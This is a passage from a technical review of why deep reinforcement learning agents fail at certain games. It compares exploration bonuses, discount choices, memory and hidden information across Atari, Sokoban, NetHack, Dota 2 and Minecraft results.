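| Game | Human | Rainbow, no bonus | With RND | With pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 |
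| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | −5 | −2 | −7 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 |
| Solaris | 12,326 | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 |

The bonuses greatly improved performance on Montezuma's Revenge but did not clearly improve it on any of the other six games, and they reduced it on Gravitar. Rainbow beat the human score on Freeway and Venture without any bonus, so a better learning algorithm was enough for those two games.

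Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped on some and did about as much harm on others, and the gains were not concentrated in the hard games. In the easy group, RND cut Rainbow's score on Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675, while pseudo-counts raised it on Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028. Ali Taïga and colleagues then tuned RND and the 2016 pseudo-counts on five other games instead of Montezuma's Revenge, and the overall pattern did not change. When they extended training to a billion frames, the only improvement on the hard games was RND's on Montezuma's Revenge.

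The study tested bonuses in isolation, but the original agents included other changes that may have made the bonuses work better. Burda and colleagues' full agent handled death differently and trained on nearly two billion frames. Agent57, with Never Give Up's two-part bonus, did far better on Pitfall and Private Eye than a similar agent without it. So the negative result applies only to the four bonuses added to Rainbow. It still shows that success on Montezuma's Revenge was a poor guide to success on other games with sparse rewards.

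### What else a game needs to have

Sparse-reward games differ in other ways that can decide whether a remedy works. Catacora Ocana and colleagues reviewed the research and identified nine such features. Two of them make certain methods possible: researchers can start the game from any situation, and the agent can undo its moves. The other seven cause trouble:

- The agent has to retrace its steps.
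- The task has several parts that the agent can attempt in any order.
- The screen shows moving things that have nothing to do with the task.
- The same action can have different results.
- Different actions can have the same result.
- Some situations end the game early.
- The layout changes from one episode to the next.

Each feature hurts some methods more than others. When two research groups added random visual noise to Montezuma's Revenge, RND's score fell almost to zero. The noise made every screen new, so the agent could collect novelty bonuses by standing still.

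Curiosity bonuses have trouble with random outcomes. Catacora Ocana and colleagues tested one in a maze of seven rooms, with a single reward in the last room. Without sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, the agent learned to reach the reward in nearly every episode. With them, it never found the reward in 40,000 episodes and mostly stayed in the first room. The reward was equally rare in both versions, so rarity alone doesn't explain the difference. However, they ran each version only three times and kept every other setting the same, so different settings might have helped the agent succeed with sticky actions.

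### Was it the game or the method?

The strongest evidence that the method matters comes from Ecoffet and colleagues' test of a simulated robot arm, which had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only for succeeding. They ran the PPO algorithm 20 times for a billion frames each, and it never found a reward. They then added a count-based bonus and ran it 40 times for two billion frames each, and it still never found one. Go-Explore found a solution in all 200 runs, using 20 million frames each. The bonus and Go-Explore used the same description of the arm and the object, but only Go-Explore could load saved situations. The bonus agent never learned to grasp the object reliably, so it kept failing before it could explore what came next.

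The term "sparse reward" partly describes the exploration method, not only the game. Catacora Ocana and colleagues define it by how unlikely an agent is to find a reward when it chooses every action with equal probability. By that definition, a sparse-reward game is one where random exploration fails, which is weak evidence of how an agent that explores in another way would do.

Sparse rewards caused failure in agents that explored by pressing buttons at random. On Montezuma's Revenge, adding a novelty bonus to an otherwise identical agent raised its score more than sixfold. But the seven sparse-reward games differed in whether agents needed a bonus and how much one helped. Rainbow solved two of them without any bonus, and bonuses did little for four others in Ali Taïga and colleagues' tests. Go-Explore beat the human score on all seven, but it used resets and trained on at least 12 billion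 frames per game, so better exploration may not fully explain its results.

Most of the failure therefore came from combining sparse rewards with a particular way of exploring. Pitfall comes closest to being hard for every method. As of 2020, according to Ecoffet and colleagues, no agent before Go-Explore had scored any points on it with sticky actions, and Go-Explore needed either resets or game knowledge to do so.

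## When do delayed danger and long horizons stop learning?

An agent playing Skiing doesn't have to search for a reward, because every run down the slope ends with one. Yet Skiing was the last Atari game on which Agent57 beat the human score. Researchers often put such failures down to a "long horizon", a phrase they use for three different things:

- The game has many steps. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight over a map for about 45 minutes, and an agent that acts on every fourth frame makes about 20,000 moves.
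- A long time passes between an action and its consequence, as with a missed gate in Skiing.
- The steps depend on one another, so the player has to plan. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a box in the wrong place can block the others.

A game can have any one of these properties without the other two. A Sokoban level can be short, Skiing takes little planning, and a Dota 2 agent can earn points from the first minute.

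### Which action earned the reward?

When a reward arrives, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions earned it, a problem called credit assignment. Most deep RL agents rely on temporal-difference learning, which passes credit back one step at a time. The agent moves its estimate of future reward in each situation towards the next reward plus its estimate for the following situation. In the simplest version, a reward at the end of a 1,000-step game changes only the last estimate after one play and the last two after a second, so credit takes 1,000 plays to reach the first action. Agents such as R2D2 speed this up by passing credit back several steps at once and replaying stored experience.

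Discounting shrinks late rewards, which makes them even harder to learn from. The table shows how much a one-point reward counts at three discount factors that Atari agents have used.

| Discount | Reward 100 steps away | Reward 1,000 steps away | Steps until a reward counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 69 |
| 0.997 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 231 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | About 6,900 |

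Atari agents usually choose one action every four frames, so 1,000 steps is a little over a minute of play. A discount of 0.99 therefore gives almost no weight to rewards that arrive a minute later. With a discount closer to 1, the agent counts nearly all the rewards that follow an action, including those the action did not affect, and this noise makes it harder to learn what the action achieved.

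Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, isolated the effect of delayed rewards. In their version of Catch, the player moves a paddle to catch 20 balls that fall one after another. The IMPALA agent learned the game easily when each catch earned a point immediately. The researchers then withheld all the points until after the last ball and changed nothing else. IMPALA now averaged only 13 catches, even after 200 million steps. Lengthening the game with more balls made little difference when the points came immediately, but it quickly made the delayed version harder. Part of the added difficulty may arise because each catch makes up a smaller share of the final total when there are more balls.

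Unrelated rewards during the delay make learning even harder. In another of their games, the player can pick up a key in the first room for no reward. It then spends 60 steps collecting apples worth a point each. After that, if it has the key, it can open a door for five points. IMPALA collected the apples but didn't learn to pick up the key consistently.

Raposo and colleagues addressed this by adding a second network that learns which earlier situations predict a later reward. The agent then gets a reward as soon as it reaches one of those situations. With these "synthetic returns", IMPALA caught all 20 balls and learned to take the key.

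### Skiing and the choice of discount

In Skiing, each missed gate adds a five-second penalty. The human tester scored −4,337, and random play scores −17,098. Even after long training, R2D2 (−17,798) and MuZero (−29,968) both scored worse than random play.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues raised the discount factor of an R2D2 variant from 0.997 to 0.9999. Its average score on Skiing improved from −14,576 to −4,596, close to the human tester's, but it still scored zero on Pitfall. The higher discount factor also made training unstable across the full set of games, so it couldn't become the standard setting.

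Agent57 avoids this by choosing a discount for each game as it learns. It trains 32 policies together, each with its own discount, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and its own weight for the novelty bonus. The policies with the highest novelty weights have the lowest discounts, because novelty bonuses arrive constantly while points may be rare. Before each play, a controller picks one of the 32. It favours policies that scored well in recent plays or have seldom been tried, and during training it picks at random half the time. The controller compares total scores without any discount, so policies with low discounts gain no advantage from ignoring later points.

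The controller soon settled on a high discount factor in Skiing, but in James Bond it started with low ones and moved to higher ones. An R2D2 agent with this controller learned to delay the end of James Bond and collect more points, scoring about 140,000, compared with about 30,000 without the controller.

Agent57's best run on Skiing still took 43.5 billion steps to reach the human score, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute this slow learning to the noise that comes with a high discount factor. IMPALA with synthetic returns took less than 1.5 billion steps, while IMPALA without them never learned the game. Raposo and colleagues were comparing best runs, however, and their results varied a lot between runs and settings. Neither version of IMPALA had a novelty bonus, so the improvement came from better credit assignment, not better exploration.

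DeepMind blamed delayed reward for the failures on both Skiing and Solaris, but the two games needed different fixes. On Solaris, doubling the length of the stretches of play that train the recurrent network raised the R2D2 variant's score from 6,566 to 52,501, far above the tester's 12,327. The higher discount raised it only to 14,815. On Skiing, the higher discount helped much more than the longer stretches.

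Short delays stopped mattering fairly early. *RUDDER* (2018), which describes a method for moving late rewards back to the actions that earned them, gives Bowling as an example of a game with a long delay, since points arrive at the end of a turn that lasts more than 200 frames. That delay may be why DQN scored only 15% on a game that is easy to explore. But 200 frames is only 50 decisions, and a reward 50 decisions away keeps about 60% of its value at a discount of 0.99. R2D2 later scored 229, against the tester's 161.

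A designer can also remove the delay by hand, but this risks teaching the agent the wrong behavior. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes adding a reward to Skiing that depended on the skier's sideways distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, and it needed another reward for speed to start moving again.

### Long games with frequent rewards

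The large number of steps in a Dota 2 game did not prevent agents from learning to play it. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced that OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, had beaten amateur teams at a restricted version of the game. The networks trained with a scaled-up version of the standard PPO algorithm, although OpenAI wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally expected long horizons to require fundamentally new methods.

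Most of the reward came from things that change throughout a match, such as gold, kills and deaths. OpenAI also raised the discount factor during training, so that the delay at which a reward counts half grew from 46 seconds to five minutes. It also helped that the networks played 180 years of games against themselves every day and that programmers had fixed in advance which items each hero could buy.

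In an earlier experiment on the one-against-one version of Dota 2, OpenAI trained an agent that earned a reward only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly than the agent with frequent rewards and reached the level of a semi-professional, well below OpenAI's best agent. Both agents played the same kind of match, but the first agent's rewards were both rarer and later, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

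Length was also a poor predictor in the 155 environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. They proved that delay alone does not necessarily make a game hard. Whether it does depends partly on how the agent assigns credit, as Catch shows.

### Positions that are already lost

A game has delayed danger if one action can take the player from a position where success is still possible to one where failure is certain but hasn't happened yet, which Fatemi and colleagues call a dead end. The length of the delay is the number of steps between that action and the failure. Delayed danger differs from a late penalty, which doesn't mean the player has already lost. A skier who misses the first gate, for example, can still pass all the others.

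Discounting hides this kind of danger. If failure scores −1 and nothing else in the game counts, then without discounting every dead end has a value of −1, even if the agent plays perfectly from there. With a discount of 0.99, a dead end 100 steps before the failure has a value of −0.37, and one 1,000 steps before it has a value of −0.00004, which would be almost the same as the value of a safe position.

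Sokoban fits the definition best. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) lists a second common trap, a box against a wall from which it can't reach any target. The game doesn't end then, and the player can keep moving other boxes. *PACE* (2026) contrasts Sokoban with sliding puzzles, where the player can always undo a mistake.

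Standard deep RL agents struggled with Sokoban. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that after a billion steps of training, agents without the ability to simulate moves solved fewer than 60% of four-box levels they hadn't seen before. But Sokoban would require planning even if the player could pull boxes back, so this result can't show how much of the difficulty comes from irreversible moves.

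Irreversible moves did not stop every deep RL agent in Sokoban either. *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combined a neural network with a search through possible moves and trained it on versions of each puzzle made easier by removing some boxes. The resulting agent beat specialised Sokoban programs on many benchmark puzzles.

Montezuma's Revenge has a similar trap, in which the player uses keys too early. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each works only once, and the final room lies behind two doors. A player who opens three of the other doors can no longer finish the level. Burda and colleagues point out that the agent therefore has to pass up doors that are easier to find and give an immediate reward. The need to save keys would explain why their best agent found most of the rooms but only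 occasionally finished the level, though they didn't test this by adding more keys.

*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) describes a DQN agent that started its training games from checkpoints in human play. On Montezuma's Revenge, it learned to collect nearby rewards but not to avoid monsters, since losing a life there doesn't reduce the score. On Private Eye, where hazards reduce the score, it learned to avoid them even when they moved fast and unpredictably. This suggests that agents can learn to avoid danger when it lowers the score immediately, though the two games are very different.

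### Why agents stood still in Pitfall

Pitfall has the opposite problem, because its penalties come early and its rewards come late. *Go-Explore* reports only 32 positive rewards in 255 rooms, while many ordinary actions lose the player a few points. Agents learned to stand still or walk back and forth near the start.

Doing nothing in Pitfall was a sensible response to what the agents had experienced, because random play scores −229 on average. The 32 treasures are worth 112,000 points in total, an average of 3,500 each, so a random player would need to find one about every 15 games to bring its average score up to zero. R2D2 and MuZero both scored exactly zero. MuZero's human-normalised score of 3% is what an agent gets by avoiding every penalty without collecting any treasure.

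Machado and colleagues name Tennis as another game where random exploration is more likely to lose points than to win them. The same incentive to avoid losing points led MuZero to score zero in both games. That score was a famous failure in the earlier game, but it counted as beating the human in Tennis because the human tester scored −8.3.

A novelty bonus can lead the agent to accept early losses. *Never Give Up* (2020) described its agent as the first to score on Pitfall without human demonstrations, hand-made features or changes to the game's state.

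### Games designed to mislead

Pitfall's rewards are deceptive, meaning they lead the agent away from the best policy. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) gives a small example on a grid. The agent could fall into a nearby pit that gave five points and ended the game, or walk further to a better goal. The best policy was worth 6.38 points from the start, and the pit only about 4. In all ten runs, the agent learned to go to the pit, because the game kept ending before it could discover the goal.

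In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) built small games around three kinds of trap. In a greed trap, a small early reward puts a larger one out of reach. In a smoothness trap, the best route lies among many bad ones. In a generality trap, a rule works until it meets an exception. The researchers had 36 planning agents, which simulate possible moves before choosing one and don't train beforehand, play each level ten times. The table shows how often the agents reached the score the researchers had set for good play.

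| Game | Lure | Consequence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, level 1 | A few coins close by | A wall closes off the richer path | 32% |
| SisterSaviour | Killing a hostage pays more than a rescue | The player can't defeat the enemies and loses | 4% |
| DeceptiZelda, level 1 | A safe exit close by | The player misses a richer exit beyond the enemies | 1% |
| Flower | Picking flowers early | They have no time to grow in value | 37% |
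| WaferThinMints | The first nine mints pay a point each | The tenth kills the player | 65% |
| WaferThinMints with an exit | Leaving wins the game | The player misses the remaining mints | 13% |

Adding an exit to WaferThinMints cut the success rate from 65% to 13%. Different agents also fell for different lures. A simple greedy search always chose the right path on the first DeceptiCoins level but never succeeded on most of the others. Agents that evolve sequences of moves did relatively well on DeceptiZelda, while tree searches did better on SisterSaviour. Anderson and colleagues concluded that a game's difficulty depends partly on the agent playing it.

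In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) then trained A2C, a deep RL agent, on four of these games and compared it with six planning agents. A2C learned to take the richer path on the two smaller DeceptiCoins levels but not on the largest, where the better coins were further away. On Flower, its score fell as it got better at collecting flowers, because they no longer had time to grow.

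The learning agent, A2C, did worst of all on WaferThinMints. It averaged −6.2 points, while the best planner averaged 8.8. A planner can simulate the next move and detect that the tenth mint is fatal, but A2C had learned from the first nine that mints are good. It might have improved with more training, since its scores hadn't settled when training ended.

A2C did much better on Invest, where the player pays points to a banker and gets more back later. It outscored five of the six planners, which had only 40 milliseconds to look ahead before each move. However, it learned to use only the banker who repaid after 30 time steps, not those who took 60 or 90. It also learned a pointless habit of running to a far corner to wait for the money, apparently because it had happened to be there when an earlier payment arrived. Planners failed when a consequence lay beyond the moves they could simulate.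 A2C could learn about such consequences if it encountered them often enough, but it could also attribute them to the wrong cause.

The designers built these games to exploit known weaknesses, so the results show that agents can fall for such lures but not how common the lures are elsewhere. Bontrager and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also uneven, because the planners could simulate the game while A2C could practise it.

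### How much evidence is there on delayed danger?

There is far less evidence for delayed danger than for delayed reward. In Catch, only the timing of the reward was changed, but none of these studies changed only the timing of harm in a game that a deep RL agent had to learn. The closest is the "umbrella" test in Osband and colleagues' suite, where only the agent's first decision matters and the number of distracting steps after it varies from 1 to 100. But the test measures whether an agent can connect an early choice with a late result, good or bad, so a low score wouldn't show that the agent has particular trouble with delayed danger.

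The best evidence that hidden traps separate hard games from easy ones concerns planners. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied "shallow traps", positions from which the opponent can force a win in a few moves. These are common in chess, even in games between grandmasters, but unlikely in Go. In chess, a search that checks every reply found these traps, but UCT, a search method that concentrates on the moves that have looked best so far, missed them. UCT had done well in Go, while exhaustive search still led in chess. The frequency of traps, which can be measured, fits this pattern, but UCT doesn't learn a policy through practice.

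SisterSaviour's 4% success rate also comes from planners, and the game combines an irreversible mistake with a tempting reward. The Sokoban results come from learning agents, but the game requires planning as well as having irreversible moves. The observations about keys and lost lives in Montezuma's Revenge are anecdotes about particular agents in one game. The Atari results can be explained without delayed danger, since researchers attributed four of MuZero's six failures to exploration and the other two to late rewards.

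## How much does hidden information matter?

Agents can also fail because the screen doesn't show everything they need to know. In some tasks, an agent without memory can never do well, no matter how frequent the rewards are or how long it trains.

### Two situations that look the same

In a test called T-Maze, the agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a signal shows whether the reward at the other end is up or down. The signal then disappears. The agent walks to a junction at the far end and has to turn toward the reward.

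The junction looks the same in both cases, so an agent that uses only its current observation can't tell them apart. Suppose the correct turn earns one point, the wrong turn earns nothing, and each direction is correct half the time. Turning up then has a Q-value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and so does turning down. Half of all attempts earn a reward, so rewards aren't sparse, but no amount of practice will raise the agent's success rate above 50%. If the agent remembers the signal, the Q-value of the correct turn becomes 1 and that of the wrong turn becomes 0.

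The agent therefore has to base its choice on the history of what it has seen and done. That history grows with every step, so agents usually compress it. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers as its memory and updates it at each step using the latest observation and action. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, normally takes a fixed number of past steps as input instead.

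Memory helps only with things the agent has already seen. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025) illustrates this with three versions of Battleship. In the hardest version, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit, so it has to remember where it has fired. In the second, a grid records every hit and miss. The easiest version also shows the ships. An agent with a perfect memory could do as well in the hardest version as in the second, but not as well as in the easiest, because it still wouldn't know the locations of ships it hadn't found.

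Sometimes the agent has to gather the missing information itself. In RockSample, another of the tests, the agent crosses a grid of good and bad rocks, using an unreliable sensor whose accuracy depends on distance to tell them apart. It has to check the rocks, remember the results and then collect the good ones.

### What four frames reveal

A single screen of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so DQN takes the last four screens as input. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, could not identify any of DQN's 49 games as partially observable once the agent had four screens. They noted that the Atari game Blackjack would still be partially observable, because the dealer's cards are face down, but the Arcade Learning Environment didn't support it.

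That judgement may be slightly generous. Montezuma's Revenge shows one room at a time, so the agent can't always tell from the last four frames which doors it has opened elsewhere. But the layout is the same in every game, so an agent can learn through practice where the key is and doesn't need to see it. In Ali Taïga and colleagues' tests, Rainbow passed the human score on this game with a novelty bonus and no recurrent network.

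Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of DQN with a recurrent layer and gave the new agent only one screen at a time. On nine ordinary Atari games, it did about as well as DQN overall, which showed that it could work out movement from memory. They then made the games flicker, so that each screen had a 50% chance of being blank. The table gives average scores for six of the games.

| Game | DQN, normal | DQN, flickering | Recurrent DQN, normal | Recurrent DQN, flickering |
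|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,070 | 1,010 | 1,020 | 1,032 |
| Beam Rider | 6,923 | 1,686 | 3,269 | 618 |
| Bowling | 72 | 57 | 62 | 66 |
| Chopper Command | 1,460 | 1,450 | 2,070 | 1,330 |
| Frostbite | 519 | 436 | 2,875 | 414 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,363 | 1,824 | 2,048 | 1,739 |

Memory helped most in flickering Pong, where the recurrent agent won by an average of 12.1 points and DQN lost by 9.9. But across ten flickering games, Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic benefit from the recurrent layer. With flickering, both agents lost more than three-quarters of their scores on Beam Rider, and the recurrent agent lost its large lead on Frostbite. Flickering made little difference on Asteroids, but DQN had barely learned that game even without it.

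Memory was more useful when information went missing unexpectedly. Hausknecht and Stone trained both agents on normal screens and tested them on flickering ones. Both did much worse, but the recurrent agent kept more of its score.

### How much did memory help R2D2?

R2D2 made recurrent networks a standard part of the strongest Atari agents. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues report in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that it quadrupled the previous best result on the 57 games. To train a recurrent network on stored experience, they had to deal with the fact that the memory saved with each experience comes from an earlier version of the network, and the current version may not be able to use it properly.

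The fourfold improvement can't be attributed to memory alone, because R2D2 also gathered experience from many copies of the game and had a better training procedure. Its results on individual games are more informative. Memory wasn't enough on Pitfall, where the agent also needed a novelty bonus. On Solaris, training the recurrent network on longer stretches of play produced a large gain. This is the strongest sign in Atari that a longer memory helped, though longer stretches can also make it easier to connect a late reward with the action that earned it.

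A recurrent network can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to hidden information. Tao and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and hid either the positions or the velocities of the robots' joints. More often than not, recurrent agents with this partial information beat memoryless agents with full information. So an improvement from adding a recurrent network is weak evidence that hidden information was the obstacle.

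### Tests built to isolate memory

Tao and colleagues propose a better test: giving otherwise similar agents different amounts of information about the same task. They call the task "memory improvable" if the extra information raises the score. If it doesn't, either hidden information isn't the main problem or something else is holding the agent back.

*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) similarly compares partially observable games with fully observable counterparts. It also measures "memory bias", the side effects of adding a memory, such as a larger network or harder training. Without this check, a researcher might mistake an agent that is hard to train for one that can't remember.

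Earlier benchmarks mostly compared different kinds of memory. *POPGym* (2023) tested 13 memory models on 15 kinds of partially observable task. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023) reports that PPO with a GRU, a fairly simple recurrent network from 2014, performed best.

Tao and colleagues tested three agents with memory, two recurrent and one based on a transformer, on tasks that included T-Maze, RockSample, Battleship and finding a goal in a maze. All three did better than an agent that had only the current observation but worse than the comparison agents with more information, so memory made up for some, but not all, of the hidden information.

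These results can't show how often hidden information causes failure, because the researchers chose tasks where it mattered and settings that let the agents learn. They left out one maze because it was too difficult. The agent had to work out where it was from a view of six squares, but the maze also had sparse rewards and was hard to explore. The agents could learn two other mazes with the same narrow view, but only with many copies running in parallel.

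### NetHack

NetHack, a computer game from 1987, combines hidden information with most of the other properties. The player must descend through more than 50 dungeon levels, find an amulet and escape with it. Experts usually need tens of thousands of turns to win. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a test for learning agents. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) describes the game as partially observed, highly random and very long.

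Death ends the game, and the next one takes place in a new dungeon, so an agent can't learn the map by replaying it, as it can in Montezuma's Revenge. It can learn general rules, but some are hard to discover safely. Medusa, for instance, instantly kills a hero who meets her gaze, so the player needs to cover the hero's eyes before she comes into view.

In 2021, a public NetHack competition compared hand-written programs with neural networks. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry, which relied heavily on hand-written rules. No entry came close to winning the game. Humans who win score about 7 million on average.

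AutoAscend kept records of the levels it had left, the monsters it had seen and the contents of its bag. But its programmers had also given it strategies for fighting, eating and healing. Hambro and colleagues credit its success partly to these strategies and partly to its use of information from much earlier in the game. The neural agents had memory too, since most of them built on standard recurrent networks.

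Many deaths had little to do with hidden information. In 32% of AutoAscend's games, the hero had fainted from hunger when the game ended, although NetHack shows the hero's hunger level on screen. Hambro and colleagues suggest that starvation was common because many agents stayed on the safer upper levels, where food runs out.

In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) trained networks to imitate AutoAscend from recordings of more than 100,000 of its games, which removed the need to find rewards. They then trained some of the networks further by having them play the game.

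| Agent | Training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Imitation | 658 | 403 |
| Transformer with recurrent network | Imitation | 1,318 | 914 |
| Recurrent network with AutoAscend's strategy labels | Imitation and practice | 1,551 | 972 |
| AutoAscend | Hand-written | 8,556 | 4,918 |

When Piterbarg and colleagues removed the recurrent part of the transformer agent, leaving it with only the last 64 steps, its score fell sharply. Older information therefore seems to matter in NetHack. But even with a recurrent memory and an expert to copy, the networks scored less than a fifth of AutoAscend's mean. Neither more recordings nor a larger network closed the gap. The researchers suggest a longer memory as one possible remedy, so poor memory could still account for part of the gap.

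*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, from 2026, comes closer to testing hidden information directly. It points out that many earlier agents couldn't see the game's menus or tell whether one was open. They often couldn't see what they were carrying or what kind of hero they were playing. A human player can check all of this.

The researchers gave an agent this information and a simpler way to choose items. In one small test level, the agent started with a ring that protected it from either fire or cold, and it learned to check the ring before choosing which enemies to fight. But in the full game, all the changes together only modestly increased how much of the dungeon the agent explored. Some of the changes made the controls easier, so the extra information alone may have helped even less.

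In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) built on this set-up and trained an agent that made the most consistent progress into the dungeon of any trained agent so far. Their method adds rewards for eating, finding better armour, gaining experience and going back upstairs, and it learns when to emphasise each one. A standard PPO agent tended to keep going down, and it entered the Gnomish Mines, an early side branch, in fewer than half of its games. The new agent often visited both the Mines and the lower levels of the main dungeon.

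Matthews and colleagues attribute the improvement to better exploration, because changing how far ahead the agent's high-level controller valued rewards had little effect. Giving later rewards more weight did help the standard agent up to a discount factor of 0.9995, but its performance collapsed at higher values. To their knowledge, only humans had won NetHack as of April 2026. Language models now play it too, as in *Agent Plasticity* (2026).

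### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft hides information differently. Players see only what is in front of them, and the diamonds are underground in a newly generated world. To reach one, a player has to gather materials and make a series of tools. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), this takes experienced players an average of 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

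*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a hand-made sequence of lessons. The agent uses a recurrent network to predict what it will see and the reward it will get, and learns from short stretches of play that the network simulates. The other algorithms in the comparison got no further than the iron pickaxe, the tool a player needs to mine diamonds.

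Hafner and colleagues blamed the difficulty on sparse rewards, exploration, long horizons and the variety of the worlds, and didn't list hidden information. DreamerV3 has a memory, but it also differs from the other agents in how it learns, so its success doesn't show how much the memory contributed. Memory also couldn't reveal the location of a diamond the agent had never seen.

Knowing how to play made a large difference. *RL-GPT* (2024) reports a 2% success rate on the diamond task for DreamerV3, compared with 20% for VPT, which first learned from YouTube videos of people playing. The videos could teach VPT how to make tools and where to dig, though not where the diamonds were in a new world. The agents also differed in other ways, such as computing power, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

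### Does hidden information predict failure by itself?

Hidden information couldn't have predicted which Atari games DQN would fail at. Hausknecht and Stone judged that none of the 49 games had hidden information, so every failure ties with every success and the AUROC is 0.5. A looser definition that counted off-screen rooms would pick out Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but both also have sparse rewards.

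In small tests, hidden information caused failure by itself only when the agent's memory was too short. In Osband and colleagues' cue test, for example, the recurrent agent handled much longer delays than DQN. A forecaster would therefore need to know both how long a task requires the agent to remember information and how long the agent can remember it.

In larger games, hidden information seems to matter mainly in combination with other properties. In a long game, the agent may need information it saw thousands of steps earlier. If death is final and the map is always new, the agent also has fewer chances to find out what it can't see. OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2 well even though matches are long and much of the map is out of sight. But the map stays the same, heroes come back after they die, and rewards are frequent.

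NetHack has none of those advantages, which fits the idea that hidden information does the most harm in long, unforgiving games. But the evidence is thin, because none of the NetHack studies changed only what the agent could see, or only whether death was final. The closest any came was giving an agent the missing menus and inventory, which helped only modestly.

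## Can a game's difficulty be predicted before training?

Most explanations of deep RL's failures came after the failures. Games such as Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack also combine several properties, so it is hard to tell which one stopped the agents. Some researchers have therefore built simple games and changed one property at a time. Others have calculated a game's difficulty from its rules and checked the result against how agents actually learn.

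### Changing one property at a time

Emekligil and Alpaydın (2019), in *What's in a Game?*, first grouped 45 Atari games by how DQN's average score changed during training. Some games with similar gameplay ended up close together, such as Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, in which the player collects items while avoiding pursuers. Wizard of Wor looks like Alien but plays differently, and DQN's learning curves for the two were far apart.

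River Raid and Venture were in the same group because DQN failed on both, but Bellemare and colleagues had classed River Raid as easy to explore and Venture as a hard game with sparse rewards. Failures with different causes can produce similar learning curves.

Emekligil and Alpaydın then trained DQN on small mazes. The agent and its target started in random places, and the agent earned 100 points for reaching the target in time. The researchers changed four things:

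- **Size.** DQN took longer to learn larger mazes.
- **Walls.** A wall with one gap slowed learning, and two crossing walls slowed it further, especially in larger mazes.
- **Enemies.** Touching an enemy, which never moved, ended the game without a reward. One enemy slowed learning, but four were hardly worse than one. Once DQN had learned to avoid one enemy, it could apparently avoid the others too.
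- **Intermediate reward.** In mazes with one wall, the agent could earn 10 of the 100 points for reaching the gap. This made no difference in the smallest maze but helped in the largest.

These effects changed in a simplified Pac-Man, in which the agent had to get from the bottom of a maze to a goal at the top. With no enemies, a small reward on the way slowed learning. The agent quickly learned to collect it and then stayed nearby for a long time, because by then it was making few random moves and rarely came across the goal. With two moving enemies, the same reward sped up learning. Enemies even helped in one layout without the extra reward, because the agent kept dying on the longer of two routes and learned to take the shorter one.

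Adding an enemy made the mazes harder but made one Pac-Man layout easier, so a forecaster can't simply add up a game's difficult properties. This evidence is fairly informal, though, because the maze results show one typical run out of five for each setting.

### Hard to see or hard to learn?

An agent that plays from the screen has to learn both what the objects are and what to do about them. *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games* (Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the difficulty of each separately. It used Procgen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels, which lets researchers test agents on unseen levels.

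One study measured how hard a game's screen was to interpret by training PPO agents on three versions of it: the normal screen, one that only separated objects from the background, and one that gave each type of object its own label. If an agent did much better with the simplified versions, interpreting the screen was a large part of the game's difficulty.

To measure how hard a game's rewards were to learn from, the researchers gave every agent the labelled picture and randomly withheld some of the rewards. In the harshest version, the agent received a quarter of them, each multiplied by four to keep the average total the same. The more this changed an agent's results, the harder they rated the game.

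| | Rewards easy to learn from | Rewards hard to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to see** | Fruitbot, Jumper, Miner, Heist, Chaser, Bossfight | Bigfish, Leaper |
| **Hard to see** | Caveflyer, Dodgeball, Plunder, Coinrun, Ninja, Climber, Starpilot | Maze |

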